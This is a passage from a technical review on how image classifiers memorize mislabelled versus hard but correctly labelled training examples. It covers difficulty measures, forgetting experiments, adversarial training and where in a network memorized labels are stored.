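Cumulative loss does best in every column, but no measure orders the most memorized images well. Part of the drop is expected, since any correlation weakens among examples with similar scores. But corrupted and hard clean examples would both fall at the top of the range, where the measures that take little compute predict the memorization score poorly. Agreement can also vary between datasets. Forgetting events correlated moderately with memorization on CIFAR-100 and almost not at all on ImageNet.

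These figures look much weaker than those of Garg and colleagues, who reported a cosine similarity between curvature and memorization of 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. Unlike correlation, cosine similarity does not subtract the average of each set of scores first, so two unrelated sets spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a correlation of 0 but a cosine similarity of 0.75. For the 5,000 most memorized CIFAR-100 images, Ravikumar and colleagues found that curvature had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with memorization, but a correlation of only 0.16.

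The 2025 paper also proves that, under standard assumptions about training, the average cumulative loss of a group of examples sets an upper limit on the group's average memorization score. A group with low cumulative loss therefore can't be heavily memorized, but high cumulative loss doesn't establish that a group is. The limit applies to group averages, not to individual images.

### What the overlap can prove

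Measures of difficulty agree about corrupted examples partly because researchers use such examples to test the measures. Wei and colleagues list using noisy labels among the main methods for evaluating memorization, and the studies of curvature, cumulative loss and cumulative gradient all cite their measure's ability to detect corrupted labels as evidence that it works. If a new measure ranked corrupted examples as easy, it would look like a failure, and its inventors would probably drop it. We therefore can't treat the success of the surviving measures as a discovery about corrupted examples.

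The measures also overlap, so agreement among five of them is much weaker evidence than five independent confirmations would be. The consistency score is one of the two terms in the memorization score. Forgetting events, learning time and cumulative loss all come from the history of one network's predictions, so anything that delays learning tends to raise all three. Garg and colleagues chose the size of their pixel changes to best match Feldman and Zhang's scores.

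Learning speed and the consistency score have a rank correlation of 0.9, although their definitions don't force them to match. Learning speed is measured on an example that the network trains on, while the consistency score is measured when that example is left out of training. The correlation therefore supports the view that the network learns an example late because few other examples support its label. But it can't separate examples whose labels have little support from examples whose labels the others contradict, because the network learns both kinds late and gets both wrong when they are left out.

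The memorization score doesn't separate useful rare examples from useless ones either. Usynin and colleagues point out that a photograph from a rare but real subgroup helps the network with at least one test image, whereas a worthless outlier helps with none. They also warn that none of the difficulty measures that take little compute estimates the memorization score directly. A mislabelled image is usually difficult and heavily memorized, but a poor-quality photograph can be difficult without being memorized much.

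Removal experiments show corrupted and hard clean examples at the same end of the ranking. Jiang and colleagues removed the images with the lowest consistency scores from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. Accuracy first improved, then fell once they had removed about 10,000 images. They explain that mislabelled images tend to rank lowest, with rare but correctly labelled ones just above them. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer labelling errors, removing the lowest-ranked images was no better than removing random ones.

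Toneva and colleagues saw a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 when they removed images in blocks of 5,000. Removing blocks with more forgetting events generally hurt performance more, but the trend reversed for the most-forgotten images, which they suspect include outliers and mislabelled images. Discarding every image above a difficulty threshold would therefore remove some of the most valuable images along with the harmful ones.

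The distribution of curvature in a network's internal representations may distinguish corrupted examples from hard clean ones. Bathula's *On the Geometry of Memorization* compared networks that fitted random labels with networks that fitted labels that followed a rule but changed rapidly from one input to the next. Both kinds of label produced large curvature, so its overall size did not distinguish them. The curvature was smooth and widely spread for the rule-based labels but concentrated in a few sharp spikes for the random ones.

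## How do corrupted examples differ from hard clean ones?

Corrupted examples and many hard clean ones rank as difficult on the same measures, but they differ in how much memorizing them helps the network. The two groups can also behave differently when training continues on new data.

### Why memorizing a rare example can pay

Feldman explains the benefit with a model in which each class is a mixture of many subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for example, vary by species, camera angle and background. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. In the simplest version, a learner often cannot predict a subpopulation's label before seeing one member, which is then enough to label the rest. The argument has four steps.

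1. A training set of *n* examples from a long-tailed mixture contains many subpopulations exactly once. Feldman calls these examples singletons.
2. A learner that does not memorize a singleton's label has to guess, both on that image and on every later image from the same subpopulation.
3. If the subpopulation makes up about 1/*n* of all images, the guesses cost a noticeable amount of test accuracy. If it is far rarer, the learner will almost never meet it again. Feldman calls the first kind of subpopulation atypical and the second kind an outlier.
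4. Each kind has appeared once, so the learner cannot tell them apart. To benefit from the atypical singletons, it has to memorize the outliers as well.

Feldman proves that

expected test error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong),

where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The chance that it appears exactly once in *n* draws is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appeared once.

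One of Feldman's examples has only two kinds of subpopulation. The table gives the calculation for 10,000 training images and two equally likely labels.

| | Atypical subpopulations | Outlier subpopulations |
|---|---|---|
| Number in existence | 5,000 | 50 million |
| Frequency of each | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Share of all images | 50% | 50% |
| Expected singletons in the training set | 1,839 | 5,000 |
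| Test accuracy gained by memorizing them all | 9.2 points | 0.0025 points |

Memorizing the atypical singletons reduces test error by 1,839 × 1/10,000 × 1/2, or about 9.2 percentage points, where the factor of 1/2 accounts for guesses being right half the time. A learner that memorizes all 6,839 singletons has a test error of about 34.2%, compared with about 43.4% for one that guesses on them. Almost three-quarters of the memorized labels do almost nothing to reduce test error, but the learner cannot tell which ones are useful.

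Feldman also considers a more realistic case, with 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the nth most common is 1/n as frequent as the first). In a training set of 50,000 examples, about 17% are the only example from their subpopulation. With ten classes, a learner that does not fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable, which is about 15%.

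### What a wrong label does in the same model

Suppose a researcher corrupts the label of an image from a common subpopulation. The learner has already learned the correct label from other images in that subpopulation, so memorizing the wrong one does not improve its accuracy on new images. Memorizing it reduces accuracy if the learner applies the wrong label to similar images.

If the corrupted image is a singleton, the training set has no other example from its subpopulation to indicate the right label. Memorizing the wrong label makes the learner wrong on the whole subpopulation, which is worse than guessing. But the learner can't identify the wrong labels, and Feldman shows that it should still memorize singletons as long as each given label is more likely to be right than any alternative. Not fitting a singleton then increases the expected error by τ₁ times a confidence margin. This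 margin is the probability that the given label is right minus the probability of the most likely alternative.

If 20% of the labels in the two-label example are wrong, the margin is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and memorizing the singletons gains 5.5 points instead of 9.2. If all the labels are random, the margin is zero and so is the gain. Memorizing a corrupted label can therefore be a side effect of memorizing singletons in general, which is a good policy overall even though that label is useless or harmful.

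The theory depends on how subpopulation frequencies are distributed. Feldman proves that if almost no subpopulations have frequencies near 1/*n*, ignoring singletons, the training examples that are the only ones from their subpopulation, barely raises the error on new data, however many singletons there are. The frequencies in a real dataset are hard to measure, partly because the relevant subpopulations depend on how the network represents images and may not match any human category. For images that never repeat exactly, the theory also requires that learning one member of a subpopulation helps the network classify others.

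Experiments support this indirectly. Removing highly memorized images lowered the accuracy of Feldman and Zhang's networks more than removing random ones did, and Becker and colleagues' penalty on memorization lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, where each class has few images. Feldman also cites differentially private training, which strictly limits how much any one example can affect the model. Models trained this way reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, while the same models trained without privacy reached 99.2% and 92.8%. Private training restricts learning in other ways too, so lost memorization may not account for the whole difference.

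Arpit and colleagues found that some regularizers reduce the fitting of random labels without reducing accuracy on real images, which seems to conflict with the theory. But Feldman points out that nearly all of those networks still fitted their true labels almost perfectly, although their test accuracy was at most 78%. They must still have been memorizing many of those labels. So a regularizer can suppress the memorization of random labels while leaving much of the memorization of hard clean examples in place, which would be surprising if the two were the same process at the same strength.

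### Which examples does a network forget first?

Networks learn both atypical and corrupted examples late, so learning time alone does not reliably separate them. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) instead measured how long the network retains each label after learning it.

In one experiment, a network was trained on half of a dataset until it fitted every label, then on the other half alone. The forgetting time of an example from the first half is the epoch of the second stage after which the network never again gives the example its training label. The second half contains many ordinary images that contradict a corrupted label from the first, but little that would support or contradict the label of a rare image.

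The toy regression from the coherent gradients example shows the difference. Suppose we fit it exactly and then train it on four new typical examples. The common weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which moves the corrupted example's output from −1 to −0.6, towards its correct label of +1. The atypical example's output stays at +1 because the new examples do not affect its private weight. The corrupted example's output never changes sign in this model, no matter how many typical examples we add.

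Maini and colleagues proved a stronger result for a linear classifier with a different loss, which keeps enlarging the weights even after every prediction is correct. At some point in the second stage, the classifier has very probably returned the corrupted example to its true class but still classifies the rare example correctly. If training continues forever, it forgets the rare example too, because random variation in the new data gradually outweighs what it had stored. It does not forget complex examples, which the proof models as members of a large group with a weaker class signal, because the new data contains more examples from that group. The proof requires more input dimensions than the square of the number of examples, or over 600 million for 25,000 images, so it is only a possible explanation for why real networks behave similarly.

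Three experiments with a small residual network tested the types of difficulty separately.

- **Corrupted examples.** Maini and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 images in each half a random wrong label. The network learned many of these images at the same time as correctly labelled ones, but forgot them much faster. It never forgot a large share of the correctly labelled images.
- **Complex examples.** In a mixture of MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, the network learned many of the photographs as slowly as the corrupted examples. Forgetting time still separated the two groups clearly.
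- **Rare examples.** Using CIFAR-100, the researchers built 20 broad classes, each with five subgroups of between 32 and 500 images. The network learned small subgroups later, but subgroup size had almost no relation to forgetting time.

The third experiment is a weaker test of rarity than the theory requires. Even the smallest subgroup had about 16 images in each half, so the second stage still reinforced its label. Most of the evidence that networks are slow to forget truly isolated examples comes from artificial data, in which each rare group had only a handful of members.

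Maini and colleagues also measured how well forgetting time detects corrupted labels at a 10% corruption rate. They report AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning time in the first stage | 0.740 | 0.700 | 0.973 |
| Number of epochs with a correct prediction, first stage | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.998 |
| Total confidence in the label, first stage | 0.947 | 0.860 | 0.965 |
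| Number of forgetting events, first stage | 0.580 | 0.300 | 0.377 |
| Forgetting time in the second stage | 0.938 | 0.865 | 0.997 |
| Learning and forgetting times combined | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.998 |

Forgetting time does far better than learning time on CIFAR-10, but total confidence does slightly better than forgetting time and doesn't need a second stage. The combined score is best or tied for best on all three datasets, which suggests that forgetting adds information that learning time lacks. Forgetting events do worse than chance on two datasets, although Toneva and colleagues had found that corrupted images were forgotten most often. Maini and colleagues suggest that their network learned the corrupted images so late in the first stage that it had little time left to forget them.

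The two measures differ more when researchers use them to choose which images to remove. Removing the images that the network learned last lowered test accuracy more than removing random ones did. When the dataset contained corrupted labels, removing the images that the network forgot first raised accuracy. Even without added corruption, removing the images forgotten first lowered accuracy less than removing random ones did.

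However, quick forgetting does not prove that a label is wrong. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from aeroplanes, the correctly labelled images it forgot soonest included planes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones. The network had been relying on background colour, and the labels of these images conflicted with the pattern in the others. The second stage detects conflict between an example's label and the patterns the network uses, and some hard clean examples have that conflict too.

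The result also depends on the learning rate in the second stage. At a very low rate the network can learn the new images without forgetting the old ones, and at a very high rate it may forget everything.

### Do the gradients tell them apart?

In *Fisher Rank Inflation*, Bathula and Joshi looked for a difference in the gradients while the network was memorizing. They took the per-example gradients of a network's last layer, subtracted the average, and measured how widely the remaining variation spreads. If a share *p*ₖ of it lies along the *k*-th of a set of perpendicular directions, the effective rank is

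exp(−Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ).

Variation split equally between two directions has an effective rank of 2. If one direction has 90% of the variation and the other has 10%, the effective rank is about 1.4.

An example's leave-one-out contribution is the effective rank of all the gradients minus the effective rank without that example's gradient. It is positive if the example's gradient lies along directions that few others share, and negative if it adds to directions that are already strong.

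In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, effective rank peaked at about 29 with clean labels, 63 with 20% of the labels wrong and 97 with 60% wrong. Corrupted labels thus have a much larger combined effect than any hard examples in the clean dataset. To compare individual examples, Bathula and Joshi corrupted half of the labels and examined three groups of examples at the epoch with the highest effective rank.

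| Group | Label | State of fitting | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-loss pristine examples | Correct | Largely fitted | 0.005 |
| High-loss pristine examples | Correct | Not yet fitted | Slightly below 0 |
| Memorized corrupted examples | Wrong | Largely fitted | 0.075 |

Memorized corrupted examples made up about 96 of the 100 largest contributors. Bathula and Joshi conclude that the measure detects memorized wrong labels rather than difficulty in general.

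The last two rows differ in both the label and the stage of fitting, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either. The low-loss pristine group shows that being fitted is not enough to produce a large contribution, but most of its examples were probably easy. The comparison lacks a fourth group, hard pristine examples that the network had already fitted. If the network had memorized those in the same way as the corrupted examples, they might have large contributions too. Some may be in the low-loss group, since Bathula and Joshi acknowledge that genuinely difficult examples can already have a low loss.

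The measure also depends on the stage of fitting. A last-layer gradient is proportional to the difference between prediction and label, so it shrinks to zero as the network fits an example. Two perfectly fitted examples would therefore have identical contributions whatever their labels. The corrupted group must have had some error left, and its average would have been different at another epoch. In a separate analysis of one run, corrupted examples of every kind averaged only 0.0125. Sample sizes affect these values, so the two averages may not be strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that choosing memorized examples raised the contribution considerably.

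The measure also separates the groups less well outside its top ranks. In single runs, its AUROC for detecting corrupted labels was 0.64 with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.84 and 0.87 for plain loss.

The results were weaker for a vision transformer, where corrupted examples made up 69% of the top 100 contributors, compared with 95% for the ResNet-18 on the same data and 50% expected by chance. The condition that Bathula and Joshi derived to explain why corrupted examples contribute more also didn't hold in the transformer. Because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, this doesn't refute their theory, but it leaves the transformer result unexplained.

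They also tested human errors, using a version of CIFAR-10 that annotators had relabelled. About 40% of the labels in the sample were wrong. Wrong labels made up 94% of the top 100, but the AUROC was only 0.61. Some human errors therefore stand out as strongly as random ones, while most overlap with correctly labelled images.

### Following uncertainty through training

A network's uncertainty about an image might also distinguish corrupted examples from hard clean ones. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measures this uncertainty with entropy, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes and zero when it puts all of it on one. The classifiers were trained on medical image datasets, including photographs of skin lesions and retinas.

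On average, entropy fell steadily for correctly labelled images and stayed high for wrongly labelled ones. But the average for correct labels includes many easy images. When Li and colleagues compared a correctly labelled but hard image of a mole with another mole wrongly labelled "melanoma", their entropy curves were almost the same. This is only one pair, but it shows that entropy alone can fail to separate a wrong label from a difficult image.

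The researchers then checked whether the network's prediction matched the training label at each epoch. Predictions nearly always matched for easy images, sometimes matched for hard clean images, and mostly did not match for wrongly labelled images. Their combined measure adds up the entropy over all epochs, counting it as positive when the prediction matches the label and negative when it doesn't. Suppose two images each have an entropy of 1 in every one of ten epochs. A hard clean image whose prediction matches from the fourth epoch onwards scores 7 − 3 = 4, while a wrongly labelled image whose prediction never matches scores −10.

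*Beyond Loss Values* (2026) reports a similar pattern in loss. Hard clean and wrongly labelled examples had overlapping losses at first, but the loss then fell consistently for the hard clean examples and moved erratically for the wrongly labelled ones. Both studies suggest that the direction of change is more informative than difficulty at any one time. Neither measure identifies every hard clean example. If the network mistakes a correctly labelled image for another class through most of training, the image's summed entropy will also be negative.

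### When the two groups act alike

Hard clean examples behave much more like corrupted ones under adversarial training, which makes small changes to each training image to raise the network's loss and then trains the network on the altered images. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after changes of this kind.

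In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often the network misclassified them during training. They then either removed the 5,000 hardest images or gave them random labels.

| Treatment of the 5,000 hardest images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 86.82% | 46.07% |
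| Given random labels | 82.31% | 45.67% |
| Removed | 85.99% | 48.81% |

Randomizing the labels lowered robust accuracy by only 0.4 points, while removing the images raised it by 2.7 points. The true labels of these images therefore harmed robustness almost as much as random ones. The same was true for a second adversarial training method. When Lee and colleagues instead randomized the labels of the 5,000 easiest images, robust accuracy declined during training, so the network was not simply insensitive to wrong labels.

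The results differ for standard accuracy. Removing the hard images lowered it by 0.8 points, and randomizing their labels lowered it by 4.5, so the images helped somewhat with their true labels but were much worse than leaving them out once the labels were random.

Lee and colleagues attribute the similarity to patterns, such as fine textures, that help to identify a class but that an attack can easily change. If these patterns are the only link between a hard image and its class, a network trained adversarially can't rely on them and has to memorize the label, much as it would a random one.

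An experiment that left images out of training fits this explanation. Adversarially trained networks reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images when these were in the training set, but 0% when they were not. The researchers had chosen images that networks often got wrong, so the selection partly explains the low accuracy.

In another test, networks were trained on only 10,000 images, either the hardest or the easiest. With ordinary training, networks trained on the hardest images reached 77.6% test accuracy, almost the same as the 78.5% for the easiest. Training on random labels would have given about 10%. With adversarial training, the hardest images led to a robust accuracy of 8.7%, which is below chance, compared with 39.6% for the easiest. How closely hard clean examples resemble corrupted ones therefore depends on which patterns the network can use under a given training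 method.

The hard images were still of some use, even under adversarial training. Lee and colleagues softened each label in proportion to the image's difficulty, so the network did not have to become fully confident in the label. In a separate set of runs, this raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 54.0% and left standard accuracy almost unchanged at 87.1%. Removing the 10,000 hardest images gave lower accuracy than softening the labels, at 53.4% robust and 84.7% standard.

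### Which properties do the groups share?

Networks learn both corrupted and hard clean examples late, and both kinds have high memorization scores. Corrupted labels are difficult because they conflict with other data, but only some hard clean examples have this conflict. It therefore helps to divide hard clean examples into those that are rare and those that resemble another class.

| Property | Corrupted example | Rare clean example | Clean example that resembles another class |
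|---|---|---|---|
| Learned late | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| Likely prediction when left out of training | Its true class, not its training label | Uncertain | The other class |
| Memorization score | High | Often high | Often high |
| Benefit of memorizing the label | None, except by accident | Can help with the rest of its subpopulation | Can help with similar exceptions |
| Retention during training on new data | Short | Longer, mainly on artificial data | Short in the horse and aeroplane test |

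The last column shows why no measure in these studies separates the groups completely. An image of a plane on a green background has a correct label and may be worth memorizing, but the network forgets it as it would a corrupted example. Random corruption therefore models how networks fit labels that the rest of the data contradicts better than it models how they fit rare examples. It is also a poor guide to how useful it is to memorize either kind of hard clean example.

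## Where in a network are corrupted labels stored?

Researchers disagree about where image classifiers store corrupted labels. Some find memorization in the last layers, others in small groups of neurons spread across the network. Few have run the same tests on hard clean examples. A network could learn a corrupted image and a hard clean one equally late and still use different parts to fit them. If it used the same parts for both, there would be a stronger case for treating corrupted examples as a model of hard clean ones.

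### Evidence for the last layers

Stephenson and colleagues trained VGG-16, a convolutional network that ends in three fully connected layers, on CIFAR-100 with half of the labels randomized. Each layer turns an image into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space, so the images of one class form a cloud of points. The researchers measured how easily a flat boundary could separate these clouds when each was randomly assigned to one of two sides. A layer's capacity is the largest number of clouds that such a boundary can usually separate, divided by the number of dimensions.

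Capacity is high when the clouds are compact. In *N* dimensions, a flat boundary can usually separate about 2*N* unrelated points. With 50 images per cloud, completely unstructured clouds therefore have a capacity of 2/50 = 0.04, and separating 100 of them takes about 2,500 dimensions.

Stephenson and colleagues grouped the corrupted images once by their wrong training labels and once by their true classes. At the epoch with the best test accuracy, capacity for the true classes rose with depth, while capacity for the wrong labels stayed near the minimum in every layer. By the end of training, capacity for the wrong labels had risen sharply in the last layers, and capacity for the true classes had fallen there. The early layers had barely changed and still grouped corrupted images by what they showed. Weak gradients do not explain why the early layers changed so little, because the gradients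 there stayed large until well after memorization.

The researchers then reset one layer at a time to its weights from an earlier epoch, leaving the rest of the trained network unchanged. Resetting the last convolutional layer restored test accuracy to more than 90% of its best value, even though the three layers after it kept their final weights. Resetting early layers did not produce a similar recovery.

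Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, found an even sharper division. They trained networks on fully random labels with data augmentation, a combination missing from Zhang and colleagues' results tables. Each network had a large encoder, such as a ResNet-18, followed by a small "projector" with one hidden layer. To test a layer, they found the 20 training images whose internal descriptions were most similar to that of a test image, and predicted its class from their true labels. These are the results at the encoder's output on CIFAR-10:

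| Training of the ResNet-18 | Accuracy on true classes |
|---|---|
| None (random starting weights) | 40.6% |
| Random labels, no augmentation | 12.4% |
| Random labels, with augmentation | 76.2% |
| True labels, no augmentation | 83.6% |
| True labels, with augmentation | 91.3% |

With augmentation, the network still fitted all the random labels on the original images, but a similar test for those labels did better than chance only in the projector. Accuracy on the true classes also collapsed there. Without augmentation, accuracy on the true classes suffered much earlier in the network. It was about 34% in the earliest layer tested and fell with depth to 12.4% at the encoder's output.

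Anagnostidis and colleagues attribute the difference to capacity, here meaning how many arbitrary labels a network can fit in a given number of steps. Augmentation gives the network a new crop or colouring of each image at every epoch, which is too many versions to memorize separately. When the researchers gave each altered copy its own random label, the network could not fit them all once there were enough copies. If all copies share one label, the network can learn to ignore the alterations and memorize one label per image. Features that are unaffected by cropping and colour also help to recognize objects.

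A further experiment supports the explanation that altered copies of an image help because they resemble one another, not just because they belong to the same class. With only 1,000 training images and ordinary augmentation, accuracy on the true classes was 54.7%. It fell to 12.4% when the researchers replaced the altered copies with different photographs of the same true class.

Augmentation can therefore change where a network memorizes. But every label in these experiments was random, so there were no hard examples with correct labels for comparison.

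### Evidence for scattered neurons

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues dispute the claim that memorization happens in the last layers. They trained two residual networks and a vision transformer on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, usually with 10% of the labels corrupted. In every layer, the 10% of examples with corrupted labels contributed about as much to the size of the gradient as the other 90%.

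The two groups' average gradients also pointed in nearly opposite directions for most of the memorization phase. Maini and colleagues interpret this as interference between the groups. However, the total gradient was much smaller than either group's contribution, and any division of the data into two large contributions with a small sum will show them pointing in nearly opposite directions.

They also reset single layers, but tested the network on the training images with corrupted labels. Resetting the last layers to their weights from before memorization had little effect on how often the network predicted the wrong labels it had been trained on. Some other layers did matter, but which ones depended on the network and the dataset, and the same layers mattered for correctly labeled images.

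In a stricter test, researchers reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze the others and retrained that layer on only uncorrupted examples. For most layers, the network again gave corrupted images their wrong labels almost 100% of the time. The retrained layer had never seen those images, so the other layers must have contained enough information to produce the labels. Failure to recover the labels would be weaker evidence that the other layers lacked that information. In one MNIST network, accuracy on the corrupted labels passed 70% while a layer was retraining but ended below 10%, so the outcome can depend on which solution the retraining reaches.

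Maini and colleagues then looked at individual neurons, or whole channels in convolutional layers. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with pristine labels and 1,000 with corrupted labels, they switched off the neurons that mattered most to an image's prediction, one by one, until the prediction changed. This took an average of 5.1 neurons for images with corrupted labels and 15.7 for the others. The critical neurons were spread over several layers in a similar way for both groups.

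A corrupted image still has the visible features of its true class, so a small disturbance may be enough for those features to determine the prediction again. The low count may therefore partly measure how little the rest of the network supports the wrong label, and it does not mean that five neurons contain the whole label.

Memorization may also be concentrated in certain directions of the weights rather than in particular neurons. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with 10% of the labels randomized. They ranked directions in the weights by how sharply the average loss over many images curves along them. Directions that many images use have high average curvature. A memorized image can have sharp directions of its own, but these differ from image to image and add little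 to the average.

Removing low-curvature directions from the first and last of the network's 12 layers cut the share of corrupted images classified as their memorized label from 81.6% to 3.5% and raised the share classified as their true class from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on unseen images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, so the edited network recognized the corrupted images almost as well as new ones. Testing hard, correctly labeled training images separately would show whether classifying them depends on the same directions.

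### Can the true classes still be recovered?

A network that has memorized wrong labels still holds information about the true classes. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, recovered much of this information with a probe, a simple classifier that reads one layer's output. Using the same corrupted labels as the network, the probe finds the main directions along which each label's images vary. It then assigns a new image to the label whose directions are closest to it in angle.

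| Network and dataset | Corruption rate | Network's test accuracy | Probe's test accuracy, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 40% | 73% | 96% |
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 80% | 32% | 83% |
| Convolutional network, Fashion-MNIST | 40% | 61% | 82% |
| Convolutional network, Fashion-MNIST | 80% | 26% | 74% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 40% | 52% | 62% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 80% | 20% | 44% |

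The probe can do better than the network because it summarizes thousands of images per label instead of fitting each one. Even at a corruption rate of 80%, the correct label is more common among the images of a class than any single wrong label, so the true class has the largest influence on each label's main directions.

However, some of this information was available before training. In a control experiment, the probe was applied to networks with random weights, and it still had higher test accuracy than the trained networks themselves, except at low corruption rates. Training usually increased the probe's accuracy at the best layer, but not for the MNIST network at 80% corruption. The 83% in the table is therefore not evidence that this network kept something it had learned.

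Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, tested whether the networks could use this information. They built a simpler probe with one direction per class and copied those directions into the network's output weights. When applied late in training, this edit raised test accuracy in most of their networks without any retraining, so the last hidden layer already contained useful information about the true classes that the original output weights had used poorly. The edit did not generally help ResNet-18, where the probes worked best in the early layers.

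### Why do the methods disagree?

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Stephenson and colleagues' reset shows which layer's changes late in training harm the recognition of new images, while Maini and colleagues' reset shows which layers the network needs to reproduce a wrong label. Both results could hold in one network, because a late layer could spoil the features that new images need while other layers contain enough information to reproduce the wrong labels.

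The training conditions also differed. VGG-16 was trained on far more wrong labels, in a dataset with a hundred classes, for up to 1,000 epochs. Maini and colleagues' networks were trained for 50 epochs, usually with 10% of their labels wrong. Applying both scores to the same networks would separate the effect of the method from that of the training.

A probe measures what can be read from a layer, which may not be what the network uses or where it stores a label. Becker and colleagues found that random labels became easier to predict from deeper layers, even though those layers had been trained only on true labels. Deeper layers can therefore make individual images easier to tell apart without storing the random labels.

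Results also depend on the type of probe. The nearest-neighbour test showed almost no class information at the output of an encoder that had memorized random CIFAR-10 labels without augmentation. Ketha and Ramaswamy's probe, when built with true labels, reached 95% test accuracy in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network trained on fully random labels. The datasets and networks also differ, but a test based on 20 neighbours is more sensitive to local disorder than one based on all the images in a class.

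Switching off neurons has the opposite weakness. A prediction depends on every layer, so damage to any of them can change it. Critical neurons may therefore appear in many layers even if only the last ones contain anything specific to the image. Retraining a layer, by contrast, can make it look unimportant when several layers hold overlapping information. With this kind of redundancy, the information may not have a single location. In language models, *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that memorized wrong answers emerged in higher layers after the network had computed the correct ones.

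### Do hard clean examples depend on the same neurons?

The most direct evidence comes from a training method that Maini and colleagues call example-tied dropout. It sets aside neurons for memorization in advance.

1. In each layer, choose a fixed share of the neurons to stay active for every example. These are the generalization neurons.
2. Assign each training example a small, fixed subset of the remaining neurons, called memorization neurons.
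3. When an example comes up in training, activate the generalization neurons and that example's own subset, and switch off the rest.
4. After training, switch off all the memorization neurons and test the network.

Every example trains the generalization neurons, so patterns that many examples share can build up there. The network can learn a label that fits only one image through that image's own subset of neurons, with less disturbance to the other images. Maini and colleagues trained a ResNet-9 in this way with 10% of the labels wrong.

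| Dataset | Memorization neurons | Corrupted examples given their wrong label | Accuracy on pristine examples | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | On | 100% | 100% | 99.0% |
| MNIST | Off | 0.1% | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | On | 99.3% | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Off | 3.1% | 90.8% | 82.7% |
| SVHN | On | 99.6% | 99.9% | 89.5% |
| SVHN | Off | 1.4% | 95.8% | 89.6% |

Networks of similar sparsity that used ordinary dropout, or simply had fewer parameters, still fitted at least 99.5% of the corrupted CIFAR-10 labels.

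Most of the pristine images that the network misclassified once the neurons were turned off were atypical, ambiguous or already mislabelled in the original dataset. CIFAR-10 had 45,000 pristine images in this experiment, so the 9.1-point drop in accuracy on them is about 4,100 images, compared with about 4,800 corrupted images for which the network no longer predicted the wrong label it was trained on. Difficulty scores can show only that two examples rank alike, whereas this single change to one network disrupted both the corrupted labels and many of the hard pristine ones, which is direct evidence that both depended on the same set of neurons.

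The training method gave every image some memorization neurons, which fixed in advance where memorization could happen. The experiment shows which images depended on those neurons, but an image could depend on them because it is rare, ambiguous or mislabeled. The experiment does not show that an ordinary network would store all three kinds in the same place.

Adding generalization neurons also affected pristine and corrupted images differently. Maini and colleagues raised the share of generalization neurons from 10% to 60% while holding the share of memorization neurons at 10%. With the memorization neurons off, accuracy on pristine CIFAR-10 images rose from 84.2% to 93.0%, a gain of about 4,000 images. The share of corrupted images for which the network predicted the assigned wrong label rose only from 2.9% to 4.9%, or about 100 images. Many of the harder pristine images therefore needed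 memorization neurons only when generalization neurons were scarce, while nearly all the corrupted images needed memorization neurons at every setting.

The memorization neurons also did not take over all the memorization of pristine images. With these neurons turned off, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 8.1 points higher for pristine training images than for test images, so the generalization neurons must have retained something specific to the training images. There was no such gap on MNIST.

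Maini and colleagues also tested atypical examples, which they defined as images with a consistency score below 0.5, in networks trained without added corruption. As with corrupted examples, this small group contributed about as much to the gradients as all the typical images together, and resetting layers suggested that its memorization was spread across the network. After any single layer was retrained on typical images alone, the network could still reach high accuracy on the atypical ones, whereas for corrupted examples this had failed for two of the later layers. Maini and colleagues conclude that networks spread the memorization of atypical examples more widely than that of corrupted ones.

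That conclusion is tentative, because the difference between the groups could reflect how much the retraining helps each of them rather than where the network had stored the labels. An atypical image has a correct label, so a layer retrained on typical images may learn features that help classify it. The same features work against a corrupted label.

Two later studies looked at minority groups, which are correctly labelled examples that lack some incidental feature common in their class, like the horses on blue backgrounds in the forgetting experiment. *FairDropout* (2025) found that changing the predictions for these examples required switching off fewer neurons than for the majority, as Maini and colleagues had found for corrupted examples. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traced minority examples to critical neurons in several early layers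 rather than only the last few. Some hard clean examples therefore depend on a few scattered neurons, as corrupted ones do, but neither study tested whether both kinds depend on the same neurons within a single network.

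## Do the findings hold for real labelling errors?

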